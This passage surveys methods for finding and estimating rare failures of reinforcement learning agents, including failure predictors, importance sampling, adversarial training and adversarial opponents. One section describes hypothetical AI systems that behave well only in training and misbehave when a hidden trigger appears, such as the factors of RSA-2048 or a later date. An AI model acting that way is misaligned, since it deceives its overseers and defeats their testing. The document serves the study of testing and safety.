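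On the humanoid, replay took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. Random testing took 11 times as many, and the predictor took about 300 times fewer. Replay found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents or for any of the driving agents. These agents had kept training after the logged failures and had learned to handle all the old situations, but they still had the underlying weakness. Replay can only repeat situations from the log, whereas a predictor can flag new situations that have the same dangerous features.

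Replaying old failures works much better on an agent that has learned less from its mistakes. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested one agent that parked a car, one that walked as a humanoid and one that drove along a road. Of 100 old failures replayed on the parking agent, 31 made it fail again, more than any of their predictor-based searches found. They then trained new agents in easier environments to make them more robust to their old failures. On these agents, replay found only one or two failures per 100 tests, about as few as random testing found on two of the three. Replay takes little enough computation to be worth trying first, but the tester learns very little if it finds no failures.

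### Do later versions fail in the same places?

The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions. The DeepMind results for ten agents only partly support this. A search that stops at the first failure will succeed if the final agent shares any one weakness with its earlier versions, even if the search would miss all the others.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check by rerunning the final version of a parking agent in 4,547 situations from its training log. The overall failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. The final agent passed in 71 situations where it had failed during training, and failed in 20 where it had passed. These figures imply that it failed again in about 40% of the situations where it had failed before, compared with fewer than 0.5% of those where it had passed. It was therefore more than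 80 times as likely to fail where it had failed before, but about 30% of its failures were in situations it had previously handled. Some of the changes in outcome may be due to exploration noise during training rather than learning or forgetting.

This agent also still failed once in 70 episodes. When failures are much rarer, the log contains fewer relevant examples, and the relationship could be weaker or stronger.

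Two groups have tried the DeepMind method on their own agents. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained agents to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. In the simpler version, only the car's initial speed varied. Random testing took 10,738 episodes on average to find a failure, and the predictor took 6. This test is fairly easy, because a tester would probably have tried high speeds first anyway. The speeds averaged 38 miles per hour with a standard deviation of 11, so if the failures were the fastest approaches, they happened above about 79 miles per hour. The second version added a patch of road with varying grip, size and location, which makes the dangerous cases much harder to guess. Random testing then took 22,252 episodes on average, and the predictor took 36.

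These gains are as large as DeepMind's, but Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that the predictor's quality varied a lot between training runs. They attributed this to agents not improving steadily. When an agent gets better, then worse, then better in a different way, its old failures may have little in common with its present ones. They tried limiting how much the agent could change in each update, but this made little difference.

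Biagiola and Tonella got weaker results. They ran 100 tests on each agent, using a predictor to choose each situation from a large random sample, much as DeepMind had done. This method found 13 failures in parking and 5 in driving, compared with 1 each for random testing. On the humanoid it found 1, the same as random testing. They think random samples rarely include a dangerous pose because each pose is defined by 47 continuous numbers. The predictor had still learned something useful, since searches that used it to adjust a single starting pose step by step found 3 or 4 failures.

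DeepMind's humanoid poses were also continuous, yet random draws were enough. One difference is that Biagiola and Tonella's humanoid had trained for fewer than 7,000 episodes, whereas DeepMind's predictor learned from 200,000. Their predictor also did not take the training step or the noise as inputs, so it could not distinguish failures early in training from later ones. And their starting poses differed by at most 0.03 in each number, so the pose may have had less influence on whether the humanoid fell.

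How similarly two agents fail should depend on how the second was developed. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, distinguish a system that improves step by step from a set of systems that are equally good but behave differently. Their example is a self-driving car with a blind spot. If the blind spot shrinks from 30 degrees to 6 but keeps pointing in the same direction, a pedestrian the newest car fails to see would usually have been invisible to the older ones too. If each car's blind spot points in a different direction, a situation that makes one car fail may be harmless for the next.

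A later version of an agent usually fails in a smaller set of the situations where earlier versions failed, but retraining with a different reward or network could make it fail in different situations. Knowledge from the earlier versions can then make a search for failures worse than starting from scratch, an effect known as negative transfer. Corso and Kochenderfer's method reduces this risk by always learning one solution from scratch alongside the old ones, and learning how much to rely on each.

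They also point out that the DeepMind method is limited to choosing the conditions at the start of an episode. In their own tests, an adversary acts throughout the episode, for example by making a pedestrian speed up or change direction as the car approaches. A predictor of risky starting conditions cannot choose those moves.

### When a failure is new

A failure can be missing from the log because the agent developed the fault late in training, or because the situation was too rare to have come up. A kind of track that occurs once in a million episodes has only an 18% chance of appearing in a log of 200,000. The mazes in which DeepMind's navigation agents failed may well have been this rare. A predictor trained on a log without that track will probably give it a low rating, unless it shares features with known failures.

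The search will then avoid the situation that the tester needs to see. If some other track in each batch of 1,000 always gets a higher rating, the agent will never drive the dangerous one, however long the search continues, whereas random testing would eventually test it. A long search that finds nothing could therefore mean that the agent is safe or that it fails on tracks the predictor rates too low, and the tester has no equivalent of the 3/p rule for random tests to distinguish the two.

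DeepMind's humanoid predictor has some protection against this, because it gives a pose unlike anything in the log a rating of about 1/2, which is very high for an agent that hardly ever falls. A pose with 32 close matches, eight of them failures, would get only about 1/4, so the search would try the unfamiliar pose first. But this doesn't help if the agent has started to fall from a pose that it used to handle, because the log will be full of similar poses with good outcomes and the predictor will give the pose a low rating.

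Alternating between the predictor's choices and random ones is a simple safeguard. If the predictor is useless, the tester wastes every second episode, and the search takes about twice as long as random testing. With a good predictor, the random episodes roughly double the length of the search, from 33 episodes to 66 for the median humanoid. The extra testing seems worthwhile because it guarantees that the search will eventually reach every kind of failure the test distribution can produce.

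Vardhan and Sztipanovits similarly alternated between the failure predictor and a second learned method, which fits a probability distribution to the known failures and draws new situations from it. They can add cases from experts or from real driving, and update the distribution whenever the search finds a failure. On its own, the second method took an average of 4 episodes to find a failure in the harder braking task but 3,991 in the easier one. When they alternated it with the failure predictor, the averages were 5 in the harder task and 3 in the easier one.

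Near misses can also help when the log contains few failures. Biagiola and Tonella's robust parking and driving agents had only 17 and 13 usable failures in their logs, so the researchers trained a second predictor on graded scores, such as the lowest height the humanoid reached or how far the car strayed from the centre of the road. In 100 tests, this predictor found 12 failures on the humanoid and 10 in driving, while the ordinary predictor found 3 in each. There was no improvement in parking, where the score was the length of the episode. A long episode may only mean that the car started far from its space.

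Xu and colleagues learn from what happened during each episode in the same log, as well as how it ended. They train a world model, a network that learns how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond, then use it to simulate episodes in new situations and see whether they end in failure. With the same number of real simulator runs, this method found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures than the best older method on parking, humanoid and driving benchmarks, respectively. It also better predicted failures outside the range of the training data, such as in parking spaces the agent had never used and on roads with more bends. This may be because knowing how an agent steers helps more on an unfamiliar road than knowing which old roads it crashed on.

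Others have changed how the search chooses situations. A search that only maximises predicted risk tends to keep finding the same failure. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, also reward the search for choosing situations unlike those already selected. They count failures as different when the agent's movements differ, and by that measure they found up to 83% more kinds of failure in driving and 40% more in parking. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts from likely failures inferred from the task, and by default tries situations at the edges of the allowed range first. That could reveal weaknesses that never showed up in training, as long as they lie where the tester expects them.

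For a developer who wants to fix an agent, finding several different failures is more useful than finding one quickly. But neither is a measure of how often the agent would fail in ordinary use. A tester who makes the humanoid fall after 33 carefully chosen episodes still does not know whether it would fall once in 1,000 ordinary episodes or once in a million.

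## Estimating how often an agent fails

To measure a failure rate by random testing, a tester divides the number of failures by the number of episodes. According to Owen's lecture slides on simulation, *Monte Carlo* (2018), estimating a failure rate p with a typical error of 10% takes about 100/p episodes, enough to see about 100 failures. For an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes, that is 10 million episodes.

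Uesato and colleagues settled for much less precision. They wanted an estimate within a factor of three of the true failure rate, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is one in 100,000, any answer between one in 300,000 and one in 33,000 will do. Random testing would still need about 500,000 episodes, enough to expect about five failures. Their faster method uses the failure predictor to test dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

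### Testing the dangerous cases too often, on purpose

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose narrow tracks make up 1% of the test distribution, but the tester gives them half the tests. Failures on narrow tracks will then turn up 50 times too often, so the tester counts each one as 1/50 of a failure. The other tracks make up 99% of the distribution but get only half the tests, so a failure on one of them counts as 1.98 failures.

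Write π(x) for the probability that the test distribution produces situation x, and q(x) for the probability that the tester chooses it. The distribution q is known as the proposal. Each result gets the weight w(x) = π(x)/q(x), and after n tests the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if test i ended in failure and 0 if it did not. On average, one test contributes

Σ q(x) · [π(x)/q(x)] · f*(x) = Σ π(x)f*(x) = p.

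The proposal cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased. It averages exactly p over many repetitions of the whole procedure, provided that the tester gives a nonzero probability to every situation in which the agent can fail. Random testing is the special case where q = π and every weight is 1.

An unbiased estimate can still be useless if a few simulations carry most of the weight. Owen gives the example of estimating the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length, planned to take 15 days, takes more than 70. Making every task four times longer on average produced plenty of overruns, but one simulation out of 10,000 carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole batch was about as informative as five equally weighted simulations. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. This gave a probability of 3.2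 in 100,000, with a variance about 1,200 times lower than that of ordinary simulation. A good proposal has to make failures common and produce them in roughly the way they would normally happen.

### Why the best proposal uses a square root

The best proposal is the one for which p̂ varies least from one batch of tests to the next. A single test contributes U = w(x)c, which has variance E[U²] − p². The tester's choice of proposal doesn't affect p, so only E[U²] matters. Since c is either 0 or 1, c² = c, and therefore

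E[U²] = Σ q(x) · [π(x)/q(x)]² · f*(x) = Σ π(x)²f*(x)/q(x).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the smallest value this can take. For any two lists of numbers a and b,

(Σ ab)² ≤ (Σ a²)(Σ b²),

with equality only when one list is a multiple of the other. Let a = π(x)√f*(x)/√q(x) and b = √q(x). The product ab is then π(x)√f*(x), and Σ b² is 1 because the probabilities in q add up to 1. This leaves

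(Σ π(x)√f*(x))² ≤ Σ π(x)²f*(x)/q(x).

The left side does not contain q, so no proposal can do better than that. A proposal reaches the limit when a is a multiple of b, which means

q(x) ∝ π(x)√f*(x).

If one track is 100 times as dangerous as another and equally common, it should get ten times as many tests.

The older textbook rule applies to simulators in which the situation fully determines the outcome. In that case f*(x) is always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square root, and the best proposal is q(x) = π(x)f*(x)/p. The tester runs only situations in which the agent fails, in their natural proportions. Every test then has the weight p, so a single test gives the exact answer. Owen calls this perfect but unattainable, since the tester would have to know p already. When the agent or simulator is itself random, even perfect knowledge of f* cannot reduce the variance to zero, because each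 episode's outcome is still uncertain.

Using the textbook rule on a random simulator would be a surprisingly bad mistake, at least by this measure. For a proposal proportional to π(x)f*(x)^α,

E[U²] = E[f*(x)^α] · E[f*(x)^(1−α)],

where both averages on the right are over the test distribution. Swapping α and 1 − α leaves this unchanged. Random testing is α = 0. Testing in direct proportion to risk is α = 1, so if every situation has at least a tiny chance of failure, it has exactly the same variance as random testing. The minimum is halfway between them, at α = 1/2.

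The square-root rule was fairly new in 2018, but Uesato and colleagues were not the first to find it. Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, date the rule for deterministic outcomes to the 1950s and say that researchers had derived the one for random outcomes "only recently". Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, had proved a more general version while working on the reliability of wind turbines. Their version covers outcomes that are not simply pass or fail, a case Uesato and colleagues left open. If the outcome is a number g, such as the speed of a crash, the best proposal is proportional to π(x)√E[g² | x], which reduces to the square root of f* when g can only be 0 or 1.

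Cao and Choe also consider a tester who can run the same situation several times. With enough runs, the best proposal moves back towards f*, because repetition averages out the randomness within each situation.

### The estimator, step by step

A tester doesn't know f* and has to use the learned predictor f instead. Often the tester doesn't know π either. Drawing a random race track from DeepMind's generator is easy, but working out the probability of that exact track is not. Uesato and colleagues get round this with rejection sampling, which only requires the ability to draw situations:

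1. Draw a situation x at random from the test distribution.
2. Keep it with probability f(x)^α. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.
3. Run the agent in the situation. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total, S.
4. Repeat until the agent has run T episodes.
5. Draw a much larger number of random situations, without running the agent in them, and average f(x)^α to get the normalising constant, K.
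6. Report p̂ = KS/T.

The first two steps produce situations with probability q(x) = π(x)f(x)^α/K. The weight π(x)/q(x) is therefore K/f(x)^α, because the unknown π(x) cancels. Only step 3 runs the agent.

The normalising constant also cancels any error that multiplies f by a constant factor. If f is ten times too high everywhere, K and f(x)^α rise by the same factor, so the estimate stays the same. This is useful when the predictor was trained on the failures of weaker agents, because it may well overestimate the risk everywhere.

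With a perfect predictor, α should be 1/2. For an imperfect one, Uesato and colleagues suggest that a larger α may work better if f is too high, and a smaller one if f is too low. As α approaches 0, the method becomes random testing.

### A worked example

Suppose one situation in 1,000 is hard, and the agent fails in it 1% of the time. All the others are easy, and the agent fails in them once in 100 million episodes. The overall failure rate is

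p = 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 100,000. Suppose also that the predictor is perfect and α is 1/2. The square roots of the two risks are 0.1 and 0.0001, so the tester is 1,000 times as likely to keep a hard situation as an easy one. Easy situations are 999 times as common, so the tests split almost evenly:

| | Share of situations | Chance of failure | Share of guided tests | Weight of a failure | Failures expected in 15,000 guided tests |
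|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.002 | 75 |
| Easy | 99.9% | 1 in 100 million | 50% | 2 | 0.000075 |

Seventy-five failures at a weight of 0.002 add up to 0.15, and 0.15/15,000 is 10⁻⁵, the right answer.

For random testing, the variance of a single test is about p, or 10⁻⁵. For guided testing, it is about (Σ π√f*)², which is 0.0002², or 4 × 10⁻⁸. That is 250 times lower, so 15,000 guided tests are as precise as about 3.75 million random ones. A tester who ran 15,000 random tests would have an 86% chance of seeing no failures.

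The drawback is that the tester keeps only about one in 5,000 situations, so 15,000 tests require 75 million draws. Multiplying f by 100 would cut the number of draws tenfold without affecting the estimate, because the tester would then keep every hard situation.

The example also shows that variance can be a misleading measure. With α = 1, 99.9% of the tests would be on hard situations, and a typical batch would contain 150 failures instead of 75, giving most testers a slightly better estimate. But the variance is as bad as that of random testing, because about one test in 100 billion would be a failure in an easy situation, with a weight of about 1,000. A batch of 15,000 tests will almost certainly not include such a failure.

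### Fifteen thousand episodes instead of half a million

Uesato and colleagues repeated both kinds of estimate many times on the racing car and the humanoid, and counted how often the result was off from the true failure rate by more than a factor of three. The table shows how many episodes each method needed to be within a factor of three 95% of the time.

| | Guided testing | Random testing | Saving |
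|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 750 | 11,000 | 15-fold |
| Humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 | 34-fold |

The random-testing figure of 510,000 episodes for the humanoid is about what one would expect, since the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes and would therefore fall between four and five times in that many. A humanoid episode took about 2.5 seconds of processor time, so using the predictor cuts the time on one processor from 15 days to about 10 hours, not counting the time to train and run it.

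Guided testing was far ahead whether estimates had to fall within a factor of two, three or five of the truth. When random testing finds so few failures, running more episodes can make its estimates worse. If just under three failures are expected, a tester who sees only one still gets an estimate within a factor of three of the truth. If just over three are expected, seeing one gives an estimate too low to be within that range, and the chance of a bad estimate jumps from about 5% to 20%.

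These savings are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings in the search for a single failure. A search can focus on the few situations with the highest ratings, but an estimate also has to account for the moderately risky ones, which may produce more failures in total because there are so many of them.

### Picking the most reliable of 50 agents

A developer often has to choose which of an agent's many saved versions to deploy. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of a humanoid agent, evenly spaced over its training, and tested each for the same number of episodes. They then picked the version with the lowest estimated failure rate.

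Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions, so it could not rank those 36. Guided testing picked a version more than three times as robust as the one random testing picked. Uesato and colleagues report in a workshop version of the paper that, in the median of five runs, the random-testing choice fell once in 30,000 episodes and the guided choice once in 100,000. All five guided choices were more reliable than all five random-testing choices. The last version from training fell once in 50,000 episodes, so a developer who took it without testing would have done better than one who relied on random tests.

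To check the choices, the team ran each version for 160,000 random episodes. This took 8 million episodes in total and 231 days of processor time, but the check was still rough because falls were so rare. A version that falls once in 100,000 episodes will fall once or twice in 160,000, and one that falls once in 50,000 will fall about three times. The guided method's advantage over random testing looks reliable because it held across all five runs. Its advantage over taking the last version is less certain. Two of the versions never fell, and the team counted them as falling once in 160,000 episodes, which may have understated how good they were.

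Average reward usually rises fairly steadily during training, but the humanoid's reliability went up and down. Some of this variation must be noise from counting so few falls, but Uesato and colleagues give a good reason to expect real variation too. The agent learns from randomly drawn episodes, and once it falls only once in 100,000 episodes, a training run of 300,000 will include about three falls. Those few falls provide very little information about whether an update has made falling more or less likely.

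Giving all 50 versions the same number of tests is also wasteful, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing a limited number of trials between options of unknown quality is a bandit problem, and it is usually better to drop the bad options early and use the remaining trials on the good ones. Guided testing makes this easier because it exposes the worst versions quickly.

### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

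The worked example assumed a perfect predictor. Now suppose that one situation in 100,000 always makes the agent fail, and that the predictor rates these situations as easy, with a risk of one in 100 million. The true failure rate doubles to about two in 100,000.

The tester treats the new situations like any other easy ones, so each guided test has a chance of about one in 200,000 of landing on one. The tester has a 93% chance of meeting none in 15,000 tests, which leaves the estimate at about one in 100,000, half the true rate. In the other 7% of cases, the tester usually meets exactly one. That failure has a weight of 2, as much as 1,000 failures in hard situations combined, and it raises the estimate to about 14 in 100,000, seven times the true rate. The average estimate is exactly right, but almost no tester gets an estimate close to the true rate.

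The 93% would also have no reason to suspect a problem. They would have seen about 75 failures, all with the same small weight, and would calculate a standard error of about 12%, but the true rate would be far outside their 95% confidence interval. A tester who had run 15,000 random tests would most likely have seen no failures, and could make only the much less precise but correct claim that the rate was probably below one in 5,000.

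The missed failures can be much more common than the known ones. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a result for the case where a variable with a bell-shaped distribution causes failure at both extremes but the tester's proposal covers only one. For example, a robot might fall if a gust from the left exceeds 4 standard deviations or a gust from the right exceeds 3. A tester who knows only about gusts from the left centres the proposal on those of 4 standard deviations. After 10,000 tests, the estimate will be about 3 in 100,000, with an apparent standard error of 2%. The true rate is 44 times higher, because gusts from the right cause nearly all the falls. The tester would need hundreds of billions of tests to expect even one fall caused by a gust from the right.

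The usual way to check an estimate is to calculate its variance from the sample, but the sample is missing the results that would make the variance large. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, show that with too few tests, the estimate can settle on the probability of only part of the event the tester wants to measure. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a check based on sample variance is likely to pass after a number of samples that does not depend on the problem.

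Guided searches have also underestimated failure rates in practice. Owen ran a cross-entropy search on a problem with two equally likely kinds of failure. The search drifted towards one of them, so the estimate was about half the true value. In a simulated moon landing, *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) reports a guided estimate that was ten times too low, even though it had the lowest variance of the methods compared. The paper warns that such estimates could lead people to deploy "overly trusted RL agents".

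### How much the safeguards help

Uesato and colleagues proposed three safeguards against this danger. One is to use predictors that overestimate risk, because missing a failure altogether is much worse than wasting some tests on harmless situations.

Raising all the low ratings does not help much, though. If the tester in the example raises every rating below one in a million to that level, the chance of meeting the unforeseen failure in 15,000 tests goes up from 7% to 13%, but the expected number of failures in hard situations drops from 75 to 14. Lowering α has a similar effect. Neither change can raise the chance above 14%, the figure for random testing, because the dangerous situations still have the same rating as the easy ones and make up only one in 100,000 of them.

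The predictor has to give a high rating to the unforeseen situations in particular. DeepMind's humanoid predictor can do this, because it rates unfamiliar poses at about 1/2. If it gave the unforeseen situations in the example that rating, they would make up about 3% of the tests. The tester would see about 500 of these failures in 15,000 tests, enough for a good estimate.

This kind of caution wastes tests if many harmless situations also look unfamiliar. If these harmless situations made up 1% of the test distribution, they would take up about 97% of the tests, and the tester would see only about two failures in the hard situations.

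The third safeguard is to run random tests alongside the guided ones, as a tester can when searching for a single failure. But adding 15,000 random tests to the 15,000 guided ones would raise the chance of finding the unforeseen failure to only about 20%. A tester using random tests alone would need 300,000 of them for a 95% chance, and guided testing was supposed to make that many unnecessary.

Statisticians often combine the two kinds of test in a single proposal, called a defensive mixture. If half of the situations come from the test distribution, no weight can exceed 2, so no single failure can dominate the estimate as badly as in Owen's software project. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly mix a learned risk score with uniform sampling when they choose training situations for robots, so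 that every situation has some chance of being chosen. They also note that reweighting cannot recover situations that the sampler never selected. In the worked example, half the tests were already on easy situations and no weight exceeded about 2, yet most testers still missed half the risk.

These limits matter more for approving an agent than for rejecting one. If a guided estimate is based on many failures and is already unacceptably high, the tester can reject the agent with some confidence, because any failures the predictor missed would only make the true rate higher. The reliability of a low estimate depends on how many of the possible kinds of failure the guided tests can realistically reach.

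### How DeepMind knew that its coverage was good

Uesato and colleagues concluded that coverage was good in both domains because the guided estimates were close to the true failure rates. If the predictor had missed situations responsible for more than two-thirds of the risk, most estimates would have been below a third of the true rate, and guided testing would not have reached 95% accuracy. That accuracy is good evidence that the predictor did not miss most of the risk.

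But a factor of three still allows smaller gaps. A tester who misses half of the risk will get an estimate of about p/2, which counts as accurate. In the worked example, 93% of the estimates would pass, even though the predictor entirely misses a kind of failure that accounts for half of the total. A tester who needs to know that the estimate covers every important kind of failure would have to use a stricter standard.

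The team could make this comparison only because it already had accurate failure rates from random testing, which took 5 million episodes in one domain and 20 million in the other. The guided estimate is needed when running that many episodes with a real agent is impractical. Anyone relying on it then has to assume that the predictor covers their agent's failures as well as it covered those of the simulated car and humanoid.

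A tester could use the training log to partly check the guided estimate. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 episodes has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in a log of 200,000. The tester could hide some of the late failures from the predictor during training, then see whether it rates those situations as dangerous. If it gives many of them low ratings, the guided estimate is probably too low. But this check cannot reveal kinds of failure that are missing from the log.

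## Training on the failures found, 2019 to 2026

A humanoid that falls about three times in 300,000 training episodes gets very little practice at the situations that make it fall. A search that finds a fall every 33 episodes could produce about 9,000 in the same number of episodes, and the agent could train on all of them. In adversarial training, researchers repeat this cycle of searching for failures and training the agent on them. The agent might learn to handle those 9,000 poses but still fall from similar ones.

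### Test, train, verify

In March 2019, Kohli and colleagues presented DeepMind's two agent studies as part of a larger programme to search for failures, train systems that avoid them, and prove mathematically that none remain. They treated a failure as a software bug, meaning any behaviour that departs from the system's specification. A specification might require that an image keep its label after a tiny change, or that a robot never enter a dangerous state.

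Kohli defended this view by arguing that engineers had faced the problem before. Programs have always had bugs, and over decades engineers built tools to deal with them, from small automatic tests to formal proofs. Neural networks are so large, and have so little human-readable structure, that they need new versions of these tools. Kohli also saw little point in separating safety from the rest of AI development, since an unreliable system does not do what its users want.

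Kohli and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial testing often makes a system seem more consistent with its specification than it is, because the search can miss counterexamples. If developers train against a weak search, the system may only learn to pass that search.

Their own training method therefore did not rely on a search. It used interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of outputs that a whole range of inputs can produce. Take a unit in a network that computes 2x − 3y + 1, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest possible output is

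2(0.4) − 3(0.3) + 1 = 0.9,

and its highest is

2(0.6) − 3(0.1) + 1 = 1.9.

The method passes these ranges to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it reaches the final output. If the worst value in the final range meets the specification, no search over those inputs can find a failure. Developers can also train the network to improve this worst value.

The calculated range is often too wide. Suppose two units both output the same number between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that treats the two units separately gives a range from −1 to 1. DeepMind's verification methods added constraints to narrow such ranges. Any property they proved had to be true, though they could still fail to prove some true properties.

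This worked on small image classifiers, where the team lowered the error rate it could guarantee against any attack. It would be much harder for a maze agent, because the ranges would have to pass through the simulator and hundreds of the agent's decisions, and would usually get wider at each step. Someone also has to write the specification. Some are easy to write, such as "the head stays above 0.7 metres", but Kohli and colleagues acknowledged that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and listed learning specifications as future work.

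### Inputs that no tester can construct

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, was taking a different approach to a similar problem. In posts from 2018 and 2019, he asked how to train a powerful AI system that never does anything catastrophic, even in situations its developers did not foresee. Shah (2019) summarises several of these posts in *Alignment Newsletter #43*.

Christiano started with an ideal case in which developers have unlimited computing power and a judge can tell from any record of what a system observed and did whether it was catastrophic. Developers could then run the system in every possible environment, train it on each catastrophe they found, and repeat until none were left. Shah points out that even then, either the environments must be limited in some way or the judge must consider whether the system's own actions were to blame. If the judge looks only at outcomes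 and any environment is allowed, there will always be one in which the catastrophe happens whatever the system does.

Real searches are limited, so Christiano expected them to miss failures. In one of his illustrations, the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would then find about two dozen failures, and a thousand times the computing power would add only ten. A system used worldwide would encounter far more situations than any test had covered.

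His stronger objection concerns inputs that testers cannot construct. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, and nobody has published its factors. Suppose a system behaves well unless its input contains those factors. This condition is easy to build in, because the system can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. A tester could understand exactly how the system works and still be unable to make it misbehave, because that would require factoring the number. If somebody publishes the factors years later, the system will misbehave once they appear in its input.

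Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which he wrote in 2019 after working with Christiano at OpenAI, treats this trigger as one of many that are easier to recognise than to produce. Nobody expects a system to use this exact one, but a system could behave well only during training by checking for any sign that training was over, such as the date. Testers can fake a date, but faking all the news and web pages that go with it would be much harder.

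Hubinger also works out how much a clean training record is worth if no such trigger exists. Suppose a system has the same unknown chance of misbehaving at every step, and that before training all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After n training steps without misbehaviour, the probability that it misbehaves at least once in the next m steps is

m / (n + m + 1).

After a million steps without a failure, the risk of one is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and about 50% over the next million. To keep the risk low, developers would therefore have to use the system for far fewer steps than they had trained it. The formula also stops working once the system can distinguish training from use, because its chance of misbehaving then differs between the two.

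Christiano did not think developers could prevent every failure. Shah reports that he distinguished benign failures, in which a system meets something new and behaves erratically, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. He wanted to eliminate only the malign ones. He also proposed letting the tester describe a situation without constructing it. The tester might write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and a second system would judge how the system being tested would probably behave. That judgement would require some understanding of the tested system's internal workings, which testing alone does not provide.

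Shah thought it plausible that adversarial training could remove every serious failure if the tester had enough extra information, but he did not see how anyone would know that it had. He thought verification would run into the specification problem, since nobody can write down exactly what they want from a general AI system.

Kohli and Christiano had different failures in mind. Getting lost in a nearly empty maze is benign, and a simulator can produce as many such mazes as a developer wants, so the RSA example gives no reason to expect adversarial training to fail on them. If failures remain after adversarial training even in simulators and games, the cause must be something more ordinary than an input nobody can construct.

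### Opponents that win by falling over

The first detailed evidence came from games between simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. Self-play is already a kind of adversarial training, because the opponents are also being trained to win.

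The team trained a new opponent against a frozen agent, called the victim. Because the victim no longer changed, the opponent could treat it as part of the environment and learn by ordinary trial and error. The opponent received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, and had no access to the victim's network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

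In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of games, and the new opponent won 86%. The new opponent lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the result.

The team hid the blocker's position from the runner to test whether the blocker's appearance was responsible. The last row of the table is for a runner that the team later retrained against both blockers.

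| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | at most 1% |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | about 10% |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did much worse against a normal opponent but almost always beat the adversarial one. A blocker lying on the ground is easy to run past, so the failure was not due to difficulty, as was also the case in DeepMind's mazes after most of the walls were removed. Self-play had probably missed the weakness because an opponent learning to play well gains little by lying down.

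The attack worked less well when the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo game, where falling over loses the match, the adversary's best strategy was to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary beat two other victims in only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attack also worked poorly in games between four-legged robots, whose positions take 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for the humanoid. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent is easier to confuse when its opponent controls more of what the agent sees.

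The team then tried adversarial training. Retraining the runner against only the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner no longer played well against the normal one. Retraining against both mostly avoided this, as the table shows. However, new opponents trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first adversary had.

The new opponents won by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them, whereas the first opponents had made it fall without any contact. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had protected the runner from being confused, and proposed training against many opponents over many rounds. They may be right, but they tested only one round in one game. The new opponents may have used tripping because it was easier to learn, and a longer search could then have found another way to confuse the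 runner.

### Why the hardest levels are useless for training

Training on a few failures at a time is slow, so researchers began to automate the whole process. One network designs levels, an agent learns to solve them, and the designs change as the agent improves. Michael Dennis, the second author of *Adversarial Policies*, led a study of how to reward the network that designs the levels. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) shows that rewarding this network when the agent does badly can lead it to design impossible levels. The surest way to make an agent fail in a maze is to wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a maze that nobody could solve.

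They therefore reward the level designer for regret, which is the highest expected reward that any policy could earn in a maze, R*(m), minus the agent's own expected reward there, R(m).

Suppose an agent gets more reward for reaching the goal sooner, and the designer has four mazes to choose from:

| Maze | Best possible reward | Agent's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight run to the goal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
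| Short detour | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Long detour | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer that minimises the agent's reward picks the maze with the walled-off goal, while one that maximises regret picks the maze with the short detour, the easiest maze the agent cannot yet solve. Once the agent can solve it, regret on that maze drops to nearly 0 and the maze with the long detour becomes the best choice. The mazes therefore get harder roughly as fast as the agent learns.

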